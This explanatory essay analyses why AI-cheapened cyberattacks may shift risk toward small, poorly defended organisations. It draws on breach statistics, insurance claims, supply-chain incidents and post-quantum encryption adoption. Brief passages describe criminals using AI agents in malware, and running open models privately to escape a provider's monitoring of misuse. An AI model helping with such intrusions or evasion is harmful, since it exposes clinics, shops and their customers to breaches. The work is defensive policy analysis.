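Many small firms no longer run much of their own software. In the British survey, 74 percent of businesses backed up their data to a cloud service, and 48 percent had an outside security provider. Outside providers were more common among firms with 10 to 49 employees (64 percent) than among large firms (42 percent), which often have their own specialists. A ten-person firm that uses a large company's email service benefits from that company's security team without hiring its own. Murphy and Stone agree that cloud providers install patches faster than customers who run the software themselves.

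Well-run services are probably the best reason to doubt that the whole long tail is exposed. In the example, every organisation had the same chance of being breached, but a small firm that keeps all its important data in such a service may be harder to attack than a medium-sized one with its own neglected server. If half of the 100,000 organisations worth attacking moved everything to services that cut their risk to a tenth, most of that half would stop being profitable targets.

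But a cloud provider can't protect customers from every mistake. An attacker with a stolen password can log in to a fully patched service, and more than half of British businesses don't use two-factor authentication. Customers also decide who can see which files. Firms often keep some old software too, like the clinic's appointment system or the manufacturer's machines. Only 15 percent of British businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

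### Whether attackers will stay with richer victims

Criminals with better tools might attack more large companies. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. One such payment is worth as much as hundreds of small ones, and a gang with limited staff would rather negotiate once.

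But rich victims are often harder to breach. Suppose an attacker would gain $1 million from breaching a large company, with a 0.5 percent chance of success, and $50,000 from breaching a clinic, with a 20 percent chance. The expected gain is $5,000 from the company and $10,000 from the clinic. If an attempt on either costs $1,000, the clinic is the better target. When large companies strengthen their defences, they can therefore push criminals towards smaller ones, as Jardine warned.

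Criminals also don't have to choose between richer and smaller organisations if AI does most of the work. In the labour example, they attacked only the richest organisations because they had enough people for only 2,000 attacks. When they could manage 20,000, they ran out of organisations worth more than $100,000 and moved on to smaller ones. Chauvin expects AI agents inside malware to adapt to each victim's computer and write convincing messages to everyone in the victim's address book. That would give mass-produced attacks some of the advantages of targeted ones. Chauvin thinks such intrusions could increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people at least tenfold, but gives no calculation to support this forecast.

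Attackers may also hold back to avoid provoking a government. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages, the alleged attackers said they hadn't intended to cause them. Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint will last, because coordination will get harder as the number of attackers grows, and no attacker can reliably predict the damage. They also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since investigators rely on traces of human habits, such as reused code and working hours.

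That last point depends on which model the attacker uses. If the attack runs through a company's hosted model, the company may notice and investigate, as Anthropic did with the cases that Guru and colleagues analysed. An attacker who runs an openly available model on a private computer can avoid this. Attacking more people also gives investigators more chances to catch the attacker. If each attack carries a one-in-10,000 risk of arrest, someone who makes 10,000 attacks has a 63 percent chance of being caught at least once. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce that risk, so arrests could still limit mass campaigns in countries where the police cooperate.

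### Why neglected organisations invest late

Defensive AI tools help only organisations that invest in them, so Murphy and Stone doubt that forecasts about the offense-defense balance apply to the trailing edge. Google may spend more as the danger grows, but a trailing-edge organisation may not buy the tools or may have no one who can install them.

Such an organisation may have had good reasons not to spend on security. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $50,000, an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and the firm could halve that chance for $2,000 a year. At one attempt every hundred years, the protection saves an average of $25 a year, far less than it costs. If attempts rise to one a year, the average saving rises to $2,500 and the protection is worth buying. But the firm can't easily see that attempts have become more frequent, because even without the protection it has a 59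 percent chance of going five years without a breach.

Many firms therefore wait until they have been breached to improve their security, and then find that it takes time. Equifax had been trying to modernise its security for two years before its breach and had still missed several of its main goals. Murphy and Stone warn that if attacks increase everywhere at once, thousands of firms will try to hire from the same small group of specialists. AI could relieve some of that shortage by reviewing code or listing forgotten servers, but each firm would still have to connect these tools to its own unusual mix of systems.

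The British survey gives a mixed picture of whether firms act before an attack. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, the share using two-factor authentication rose from 35 to 43 percent in a year, and the share with an outside security provider rose from 39 to 44 percent. But the share of firms with 10 to 49 employees that had assessed their security risks fell from 48 to 41 percent. Some interviewees said that well-known attacks on other companies had made their managers take the danger more seriously.

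Firms also have little reason to prevent harm to others. If a shop loses its customers' card details, the customers and their banks bear much of the cost. Murphy and Stone propose setting a legal minimum standard for security and letting people sue companies that lose their data through poor security. They concede that this would mainly influence large firms, since small ones may not know the law or have enough money at stake. For small firms, they suggest that governments pay for security audits or provide them directly.

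Defenders could also make attacks less profitable without waiting for every firm to improve its security. Herley suggests creating fake targets, such as empty online bank accounts, to waste attackers' effort. If nine out of ten apparent targets were convincing fakes, a 10 percent chance of success would fall to 1 percent, enough to cancel a tenfold cut in the cost of an attempt. A bank or cloud provider could run the fakes for all its customers. The fakes would have to fool AI agents as well as people, because an attacker whose agent could recognise a fake for a few cents would lose very little.

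## How risk and protection spread between systems

A clinic's security depends partly on other organizations. The clinic can estimate whether an attack on it would be profitable and buy enough protection to make it unprofitable, but intruders may still reach its records through the company that handles its billing. An automatic update may also fix a flaw without anyone at the clinic asking for it.

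### Sum, weakest and strongest

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian distinguished three ways separate efforts combine. Let x₁ and x₂ be the effort that two organisations put into security, and F the resulting protection.

| Case | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | F = x₁ + x₂ | Two companies review the code of a library they both use, and every flaw that either removes helps both |
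| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂) | Two hospitals share a patient database, and a password stolen from either opens all of it |
| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂) | The company with the better researchers finds the flaw in a common program, and everyone gets the fix |

Suppose F units of security effort give an organization a 1 − e^(−F) chance of getting through a year without a breach. Each unit costs $1,000, and a safe year is worth $100,000 to a bank and $10,000 to a clinic. Each adds effort until any more would cost more than it brings in. Acting alone, the bank would stop at ln 100, or about 4.6 units, for a 99 percent chance of a safe year, and the clinic would stop at ln 10, or about 2.3 units, for a 90 percent chance.

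If their efforts add up, or if only the best effort counts, the bank supplies 4.6 units and the clinic none, and both are 99 percent safe. If only the weakest effort counts, both stop at 2.3 units, because anything more from the bank would be wasted. If AI then makes security work ten times cheaper for the bank alone, both organisations become 99.9 percent safe in the total-effort and best-shot cases, but nothing changes in the weakest-link case.

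Varian worried that free riding leaves too little protection overall. The bank ignores what others gain from its work. If a thousand such clinics depended on the same library, about 9.2 units of effort would be worthwhile for the group, twice what the bank has reason to supply.

Real systems combine these cases. Finding a flaw in a common library is close to a best-shot problem, but installing the fix across a hospital network is a weakest-link problem, because any unpatched computer lets an intruder in.

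### When others' neglect changes what protection is worth

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk also depends on what other firms do. In their first example, an airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to an unscreened bag from another carrier, so the screening protects it less than it seems to.

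The same reasoning applies to connected companies. Suppose a firm can pay c to remove its own yearly chance p of a breach that costs L. It also has j unprotected partners, each with a chance q of passing a breach on to it, and its protection doesn't stop those. If a second breach in the same year adds no further cost, the protection is worth buying when

c < p × L × (1 − q)^j.

If a firm faces a 10 percent direct risk of a $1 million loss each year, and a 5 percent risk from each unprotected partner, protection is worth $100,000 a year when it has no such partners. That falls to about $60,000 with ten unprotected partners and about $7,700 with fifty.

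Identical firms can therefore end up either all protected or all unprotected, and in both cases no firm has a reason to change on its own. In a group of 51, protection that costs $50,000 is worthwhile for a firm only if at least 37 of the others have it, so persuading 37 firms is enough to make it worthwhile for the other 14. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes how Kunreuther and Heal would reach that point with a mix of regulation, insurance and third-party inspections.

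This discouraging result applies only to protection that leaves the route through partners open, such as patching one's own servers. When the protection limits what a partner's account can do, neglect by others is a reason to spend more. If the $50,000 removed both kinds of risk, it would save $100,000 a year with no unprotected partners and about $461,000 with ten.

### One supplier and more than 700 customers

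Many organisations connect their systems to a supplier's with a stored token, which gives access without a password or a second proof of identity. Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, which contained sales contacts and support requests. Drift's owner, Salesloft, reported that intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from one customer after another. Google, which investigated, said the theft might affect more than 700 organisations.

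Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Cloudflare, which all sell security products, were among the victims. The intruders didn't need a flaw in any of those products. They searched the stolen text for passwords and cloud access keys, so they could use data from one victim to break into another. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied data and replaced them.

The intruders also tried a stolen token on Okta, which makes login software, and failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. An assessor can therefore learn much about a company's exposure to its suppliers without inspecting them, by checking what each supplier's credentials give access to and where they can be used from. This check would not show which supplier is about to have its credentials stolen.

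### Common components and hijacked devices

The log4j flaw of 2021 spread risk without anyone breaking into a supplier, because the faulty code was already inside thousands of products. Most of the affected Java packages used log4j only through other packages, often several steps removed, so many owners didn't know it was there. A bank with excellent engineers ran the same faulty code as a clinic with none, and the bank's only advantage was that it could find and replace the code sooner.

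In a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance, Geer and six colleagues argued for more variety in software. If almost every computer runs the same software, they wrote, one flaw exposes almost all of them, and a worm can spread through the whole population.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 firms with a shared supplier, using a variety of products changes how breaches cluster but not their average number. If each product has a 10 percent chance a year of a flaw that attackers exploit everywhere, an average of 100 firms are breached each year, whether the 1,000 use one product or ten equally popular ones. With one product, all 1,000 are breached in the same year about once a decade, while with ten products the chance of that happening in a given year is one in ten billion.

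One advantage of a common product is that everyone can pay for a single thorough search for flaws. If that search halves the chance of a flaw, the average number of firms hit falls to 50 a year, but the rare bad year still hits all 1,000. AI search makes this trade more attractive, as the Firefox case shows, but Geer's objection about disasters still applies. Variety within a firm is less useful than variety between firms. If a firm runs two of the ten products and a flaw in either would let an intruder in, its yearly risk rises from 10 to 19 percent.

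Hijacked devices can harm organisations that share no supplier or software with them. In 2025, the Aisuru botnet, a network of hijacked routers and cameras, flooded a target with 29.7 terabits of traffic per second. Estimates of its size ran from one to four million devices, so each had to send only about 7 to 30 megabits per second on average, less than many home connections carry. Because the attackers combine the bandwidth of many devices, flawless code wouldn't help the target. It needs enough capacity to absorb the traffic, which it usually has to rent from a large provider.

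Old routers also help intruders hide. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon reached American infrastructure operators through hundreds of outdated home and office routers, which made its traffic look local. In an operation that became public in January 2024, the FBI removed the malware and added protection against reinfection, but restarting a router undid that protection.

### A weakness in shared mathematics

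Cryptography is probably the most widely shared component. Public-key algorithms let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and they produce the digital signatures that prove a website or software update is genuine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on.

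Because the flaws are in the mathematics, they affect careful and careless users alike. Mozilla's bug fixes don't remove them, and neither does formal verification, because attackers can exploit a flawed algorithm even when the program implements it correctly.

OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), nobody has disclosed whether the findings weaken the assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda read an NSA advisory of 2 December as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure of that reading because the agency had specified the alternatives in earlier guidance.

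For *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) scanned 70,000 internet addresses that offered web, email and other encrypted services. Two 256-bit elliptic curves protected 53 percent of successful connections.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, which the December findings don't affect. But a few days earlier, Anthropic had published details of a separate, theoretical weakness in two of these standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that this weakness allows no practical attack, though Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

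Websites that have switched use a hybrid of one old and one new algorithm. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic, so the hybrid is a best-shot design, as strong as the stronger algorithm. Signatures are more like a weakest link. A browser decides which websites to trust by tracing their certificates back to a small set of root certificates. Hurst points out that if attackers can forge certificates under an old root, every device that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement.

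So far, the switch has covered only the first of these jobs. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a million websites three times up to March 2026. Of the 684,494 that responded reliably, nearly half used the hybrid by default, and none used post-quantum signatures.

### Who can replace it quickly

Cloudflare (2026) has brought its deadline for a complete switch forward from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. American federal agencies have until 2030, and Britain's cybersecurity agency still recommends a measured pace for most users. Devices that check their own updates with an algorithm built into the hardware are among the slowest to switch. Hurst warns that changing the algorithm may mean replacing the circuit board, and that equipment bought today could still be running in twenty years. Otto quotes Chris Hickman of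 Keyfactor, a security vendor, who expects organisations short of money and staff to struggle most.

The existing figures support Hickman, but the biggest difference is between systems that a large provider runs and systems that their owners run. The first two rows below use the shares Wickramasinghe and colleagues published for each group.

| Systems tested | Using post-quantum key exchange | Measured by |
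|---|---|---|
| Websites that a provider probably manages | 76% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Websites that the owner probably manages | 7.5% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Web servers contacted directly | 9.1% | Haque and colleagues |
| Servers for sending email | 0.45% | Haque and colleagues |
| Remote desktop access | 0.01% | Haque and colleagues |

The table probably overstates websites' adoption of the post-quantum algorithms, which work only with the newest version of the web's encryption protocol. The sample leaves out another 74,585 sites that did not accept that version. Including them would lower overall adoption from 49 to 44 percent.

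A healthcare website can be only partly protected. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found the hybrid on 51 percent of healthcare websites, while Haque and colleagues found almost none on healthcare organisations' own servers. The samples differ, but the gap is probably mainly because many visitors connect to a company such as Cloudflare, which fetches the page from the clinic's server over a second connection. The visitor's connection can be up to date even if the one to the clinic's server is not.

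Replacing an old encryption algorithm can't undo every loss. If someone has already recorded a clinic's traffic and later learns to break the old algorithm, upgrading the server won't make the recording unreadable. For records that must stay private for decades, each month of delay in upgrading adds to what an attacker could eventually read.

### Whether attackers move next door

A firm that strengthens its defences may only divert attackers to other firms. Economists have studied this effect in car theft. A thief can see a steering-wheel lock through the window and steal a different car instead. Lojack, a radio transmitter that leads police to a stolen car, is hidden, so thieves cannot tell which cars to avoid.

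Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compared American cities before and after the introduction of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter used to track stolen cars. They estimated in 1998 that every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Most of the benefit went to people without the device. Because buyers received less than a tenth of it, too few people bought one.

The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford put it in every new car of certain models in some states. Thieves could tell from the model and the state which cars had it. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of the protected cars fell by almost half, while thefts of the same models rose in nearby states that the programme didn't cover. The device's effect on unprotected cars evidently depended on whether thieves could tell which cars had it.

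A login page that asks for a second proof of identity is a visible defense, while decoy accounts and network monitoring are mostly hidden. An intruder who uses a decoy account may reveal a technique that a security company can then block for all its customers. Lojack, a tracking device hidden in cars, also benefited people who didn't own one, but it led police to thieves and to the workshops that dismantled stolen cars. Intruders in countries that tolerate them seldom face arrest, so hidden defenses probably deter them less than Lojack deterred car thieves.

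Another difference is that a car thief can take only one car at a time, while automated attackers can attack many targets at once. Whether hardening a target sends an attack elsewhere or prevents it depends on what limits the attackers. In the earlier labour example, they have enough people for 2,000 attacks a year, but 10,000 targets are worth attacking. If one target hardens, they move to another and still carry out 2,000 attacks. If AI lets them carry out 20,000, they already attack all 10,000, so when one target hardens enough to become unprofitable, the total falls by one. Automation could therefore reduce displacement even as it increases the number of attacks.

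Attackers can also target the same victims with a different method. Microsoft announced that Office would block macros, which are small programs inside documents, by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint then saw criminals' use of attachments with macros fall by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of disc images, shortcuts and similar files rose by about 175 percent. The two types of attachment started from different baselines, so these percentages don't show whether malicious attachments became rarer overall.

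Displacement is weakest when almost everyone gets the protection. The European Union required electronic immobilisers in all new cars from 1998, and Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that the rule substantially reduced Dutch car theft, even after counting the thefts that shifted to older cars.

### Protection that arrives by default

Protection can spread faster through software than through new cars, because nobody has to buy anything. In 2021, Google turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people who hadn't asked for it. It later reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half.

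The move to post-quantum cryptography offers a better test, because outsiders measured it across countries with different policies. In March 2026, adoption averaged 32.4 percent in countries with official target dates in 2030 or 2031 and 45.7 percent in countries with later dates. Most of that gap came from differences in who ran the websites. Among sites that owners probably managed themselves, adoption was 9.6 percent in the countries with earlier dates and 8.4 percent in those with later dates. Among Cloudflare's customers, it was 93.5 and 94.1 percent. The deadlines were still years away and may yet have an effect, but nearly all the progress until then had come from providers' defaults. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found that the new method added no noticeable delay, which made it easy for providers to choose as a default.

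Providers can extend some protection to the servers that customers run themselves. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a system that tests which algorithms a customer's server supports and prefers a post-quantum one where possible. The system covers 45 billion connections a day. It can't supply an algorithm that the server lacks, so a clinic with an old server still has to upgrade that server.

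*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found post-quantum adoption concentrated among a few large providers. Cloudflare and Fastly accounted for nearly 70 percent of the adoption that Wickramasinghe and colleagues observed. Because of this concentration, two companies' decisions could protect hundreds of thousands of websites in a few months, but the concentration also recreates the monoculture that Geer warned about. On 18 November 2025, one oversized configuration file at Cloudflare made large numbers of websites unreachable for hours.

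Fixes to shared libraries take longer to spread, as with wolfSSL. The work often starts with a few volunteers, who have little reason to do as much as all their users would want. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. By November, maintainers had received but not patched 4,458 of Project Glasswing's findings. Split evenly among those findings, the fund would provide about $7,900 for each, enough for several days of a skilled programmer's time, though finding programmers who know the code may be harder than paying them.

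### Who has had the strongest models

When Glasswing began in April, its members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026). Roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

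Choosing such partners makes sense if their work is a best shot, a single strong effort that everyone else benefits from. One software vendor with a strong model can protect thousands of customers, who only have to install its fixes. The approach does nothing for flaws that no vendor is responsible for, such as a clinic's badly configured server or its abandoned appointment system. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the roughly 200 partners would be about one in a thousand of that group.

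Access is also uneven between countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list of 14 countries described as friendly to the United States. None of them is in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic has since widened access to its models. It added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product in August. In October it expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports. At the end of November it extended access to approved American public-sector teams, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

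Small organisations can now use the underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and anyone can use Fable. But a clinic usually lacks a security team that could pass the vetting for Mythos and act on its findings. It also has little code of its own to scan.

There is a case for vetting users, because a model that finds flaws for a hospital would also find them for a ransomware gang. But vetting gives defenders only a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected that many other developers would have models of similar strength within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Small organisations would then face attackers with such models before most had anyone who could use one in defence.

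It is hard to establish how much the early access has helped small organisations. Anthropic's June announcement doesn't give the size of the new partners, and a count of patched libraries doesn't show how many clinics run the patched versions. The closest available measurement concerns a different kind of protection, post-quantum encryption. Haque and colleagues found that organisations with post-quantum web servers had slightly higher median revenues and more employees than those without. Most small organisations had not started converting their servers, but those that had were just as likely as large ones to have converted all of them.

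Some of the inequality comes from differences in information. Anthropic and OpenAI know which algorithms their models weakened, so they can replace those first. They have good reason not to publish the list, since attackers would use it too. Without it, a hospital with hundreds of old devices has to treat all its older public-key cryptography as suspect when deciding which devices to replace first.

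## What breach data show for single organisations and for the whole

In 2025, Healey and Jain used published security data to find out whether defenders as a whole were gaining on attackers. They sorted the data into threat (how hard attackers have to work), vulnerability (how easy systems are to attack) and consequence (the harm that results). For each category, they identified the trends they would expect if defenders were gaining, then looked for them. Threat and vulnerability had improved, but consequences mostly had not.

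### Better defences without less harm

| | Expected if defenders are gaining | Some of the trends Healey and Jain found |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers need harder methods, and defenders catch them sooner | Breaches that relied on tricking somebody fell by about 25%. The time to detect and eject an intruder fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about 12. |
| Vulnerability | Flaws are less serious, and owners fix them sooner | The median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. The share of serious findings in penetration tests, where hired testers try to break in, fell from 20% to 11%. |
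| Consequence | Fewer incidents, lower losses, fewer disasters | Reported incidents rose about 6.5-fold between 2008 and 2024. Only insurance payouts for catastrophes clearly fell. |

Healey and Jain suggest that better defences drive out the weakest criminals and leave fewer but more dangerous ones. Differences in which organisations the figures cover may explain just as much. The times for fixing flaws come from Cobalt, which customers pay to test their systems, and the detection times come from Mandiant, which companies hire to investigate break-ins. The incident totals also include organisations that never buy such services. Paying customers can therefore become harder to breach while the total number of victims grows.

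Some of the evidence on harm is thin. Healey and Jain counted the emergencies that national governments and American states had declared over cyber incidents. They found none before 2015 and a growing number since, but most were responses to a single attack, on Colonial Pipeline in 2021.

The time attackers took to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five by 2023, which is an ambiguous sign of progress. Healey and Jain suggest that faster patching forces attackers to hurry, but attackers may simply have become faster. AI can now build some exploits from a patch within hours.

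Newer figures suggest that patching has slowed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fix them rose from 32 to 43 days.

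The typical organisation also had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. If an organisation's list grew from 100 flaws to 150, it would have fixed 38 in the first year and 39 in the second, so the number left open would have risen from 62 to 111.

Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 percent of breaches and by using stolen login details in 13 percent. Healey and Jain's framework counts a shift from stolen logins to exploits as progress, because it means attackers can no longer just log in. But with patching this slow, the shift could also mean that exploiting flaws has become easier.

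### How the risk changed for large and small firms

Healey and Jain took their figures on firm size from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored. The study draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. It counts any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information, so an outage can count even if nobody stole anything. Reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024.

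The researchers also counted each organisation's incidents in successive 12-month periods and used a statistical model to estimate its chance of having at least one in a year. That chance rose from 2.5 to 9.3 percent for a typical organisation. It more than doubled for firms with annual revenue under $100 million and fell by a third for firms with annual revenue over $100 billion.

Healey and Jain describe the safer group as firms with over $1 billion in revenue, but the Cyentia Institute's finding covers a far smaller group, perhaps a hundred companies worldwide. The study's summary also differs from its main text, giving the fall as 50 percent and the limit for small firms as $1 billion. The direction of the two trends is therefore more certain than their size.

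The 9.3 percent figure is also much too high for an average business. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so the model divides incidents by the number of organisations already in the database. At 12,000 incidents a year, a 9.3 percent chance implies a pool of about 130,000 organisations, which excludes small firms that have never had a reported incident. Nearly all of the very largest companies are probably in the database, so the estimate for them should be more accurate.

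Comparisons between firms of different sizes depend heavily on this denominator. In the Cyentia Institute's model, a firm with over $100 billion in revenue is about six times as likely to have an incident in a year as one with under $10 million. When the institute also divided incidents by the estimated number of firms of each size, the largest firms had about 1,200 times as many incidents each as the smallest. Part of the difference between the two results arises because the second measure includes repeat incidents at the same firm.

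Both measures show the gap narrowing. By the second, it was about 15,000 to one in 2009. The narrowing doesn't mean the largest firms became safer, because the measure seems to compare each group's share of incidents with its share of firms. The largest firms' figure fell almost sixfold, but total incidents rose about 6.5-fold, so their incidents per firm hardly changed if the total number of firms stayed the same. The very largest firms may therefore have become safer or only avoided the increase that smaller ones saw.

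This divergence began long before current AI. The data end in 2024, before models could find hundreds of flaws in a browser or carry out most of an intrusion. The study's explanations are only guesses, such as that criminals went after easier victims in bulk, or that small firms adopted technology faster than they could protect it.

To detect an effect of AI, researchers would have to look for a break in these trends. A doubling over 16 years is a rise of about 4.4 percent a year, and a fall of a third over the same period is a drop of about 2.5 percent a year. A 5 percent rise in small firms' risk in 2026 would not by itself be a sign of AI, because that risk was already rising about that fast. The Cyentia Institute's 2026 edition examines the costliest 5 percent of incidents from the past five years, so it does not extend the trend by firm size.

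The cost data are harder to interpret, partly because most incidents in the main database have no recorded loss. The 2025 study's trend line shows the median loss rising from $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million in 2024, adjusted for inflation, but the median of the losses recorded for 2024 was only $950,000. Incidents from the same year gathered by Feedly, which monitors news and other current reports, had a median loss of $28.5 million, but news outlets are more likely to cover big breaches.

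Losses also moved in different directions for different attacks. The median ransomware loss rose 20-fold, while the 90th-percentile loss from other intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. At least one kind of severe incident has therefore become less costly.

### Newer counts by size

Verizon's latest data cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. Of 22,625 breaches, 7,153 hit organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 466 hit larger ones. The size of the victim was unknown in the other 15,006.

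Small organisations account for 94 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data where the victim's size is known, but their share of all breaches in the data could be anywhere from 32 to 98 percent. Even the exact share would not show how likely a small organisation is to be breached. The US Small Business Administration estimates that 99.9 percent of American businesses are small, although it uses a different cut-off. If that were also true of the organisations in Verizon's data, a large organisation would still have about 65 times as many breaches as a small one, on average.

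Verizon says that ransomware affects small organisations disproportionately, though the difference is slight. They made up about 96 percent of ransomware victims of known size and 94 percent of victims of known size across all breaches.

The small-organisation breaches are also suspiciously uniform. After rounding, outsiders caused 100 percent of them, all for money, whereas insiders were involved in 19 percent of healthcare breaches. People in small firms must sometimes email data to the wrong person, so the pattern probably reflects which cases reach Verizon's contributors.

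Insurers know how many firms they cover, so they can calculate claim rates. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers Europe and Britain, among other markets, and Coalition insures more than 100,000 organisations in five countries. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) analyses 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024 but does not include the number of firms insured.

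| Source | Smaller firms | Larger firms | Result is a share or a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | Sharp rise in how often they claim and in the cost | Fewest claims in five years, for mid-size and large firms | Rate |
| Coalition | Claim a fifth as often as larger firms | Average loss fell 7% to $268,000 | Rate |
| NetDiligence | 98% of claims | 2% of claims | Share |

Chubb's result most closely matches the pattern in the Cyentia Institute's study, with larger firms improving and small ones getting worse. Coalition's result doesn't contradict this pattern, because larger firms can still file claims more often than small ones even as the gap narrows.

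The American data are less clear. Chubb (2026) reports less frequent claims for firms of all sizes between 2020 and 2022, but also a general increase among small and medium-sized firms.

These sources also define small and large firms differently. NetDiligence classes a firm with $500 million in revenue as small, Chubb classes it as mid-size in its American figures, and Coalition puts it in the larger group. Dividing firms only into small and large can hide problems among mid-size firms. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that mid-size firms are attractive targets but seem less likely to have defences that match their risk.

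The trend also depends on whether one counts claims or money. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's claims rate rose 3 percent in 2025, to 1.54 percent, while the average claim fell 19 percent, to $116,000. Multiplying the two gives an average cost of about $1,800 per policyholder, 17 percent less than a year earlier.

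NetDiligence's figures show how much weighting matters. According to Carrier Management (2025), large companies made 2 percent of claims but accounted for more than half of all costs, so their average claim cost at least 49 times as much as the average claim from a smaller firm. But smaller firms made 66 of the 122 claims for $5 million or more.

Insured firms are not typical of all firms, because an insurer can turn down applicants with poor security. A clinic that can't meet an insurer's conditions may have no policy, and would then be missing from the claims data. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) has claims data up to June 2026, but only for mid-size and large firms. It concludes that containing an attack affects losses far more than the number of attempts does.

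Sophos (2026), a report by a company that sells security products, has one of the few results that include attacks the victims stopped. Among organisations with 100 to 250 employees, 34 percent halted a ransomware attack before the criminals encrypted data or began extortion, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. An attack on the smaller organisations was therefore about 1.2 times as likely to reach encryption or extortion. This difference is fairly modest, but the comparison excludes organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which include most clinics and shops.

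### Reports from autumn 2026

These datasets all end before the autumn of 2026, when authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States reported or warned of more attacks (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026; Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026; Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

| Authority | What it reported | Earlier level | Number of organisations at risk |
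|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 24 November | "A marked rise" since September in attacks using AI tools | No figure | Not given |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October | Fewer than 200 a month in spring | Not given |
| FBI, 5 December | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October | No figure | Not given |

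Japan's figure is the most informative because it can be compared with an earlier period. The regulator received about 52 reports a day in October, roughly eight times as many as in the spring. The number of Japanese organisations can't have grown nearly that much in six months, so an increase in targets doesn't explain the rise.

One attack can lead to many breach reports. If intruders break into a supplier with 100 customers, each customer may have to file one. A report may also come weeks after the break-in. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share. The figures also don't show whether the victims were small organisations or well-defended ones.

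The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If so, well-run organisations have kept most of their protection, while others face more attacks. But the British government's survey of businesses found that many don't follow good practice. The agency's sample may make good practice look more effective than it is, because an attack that defeats a well-run network is more likely to go unnoticed.

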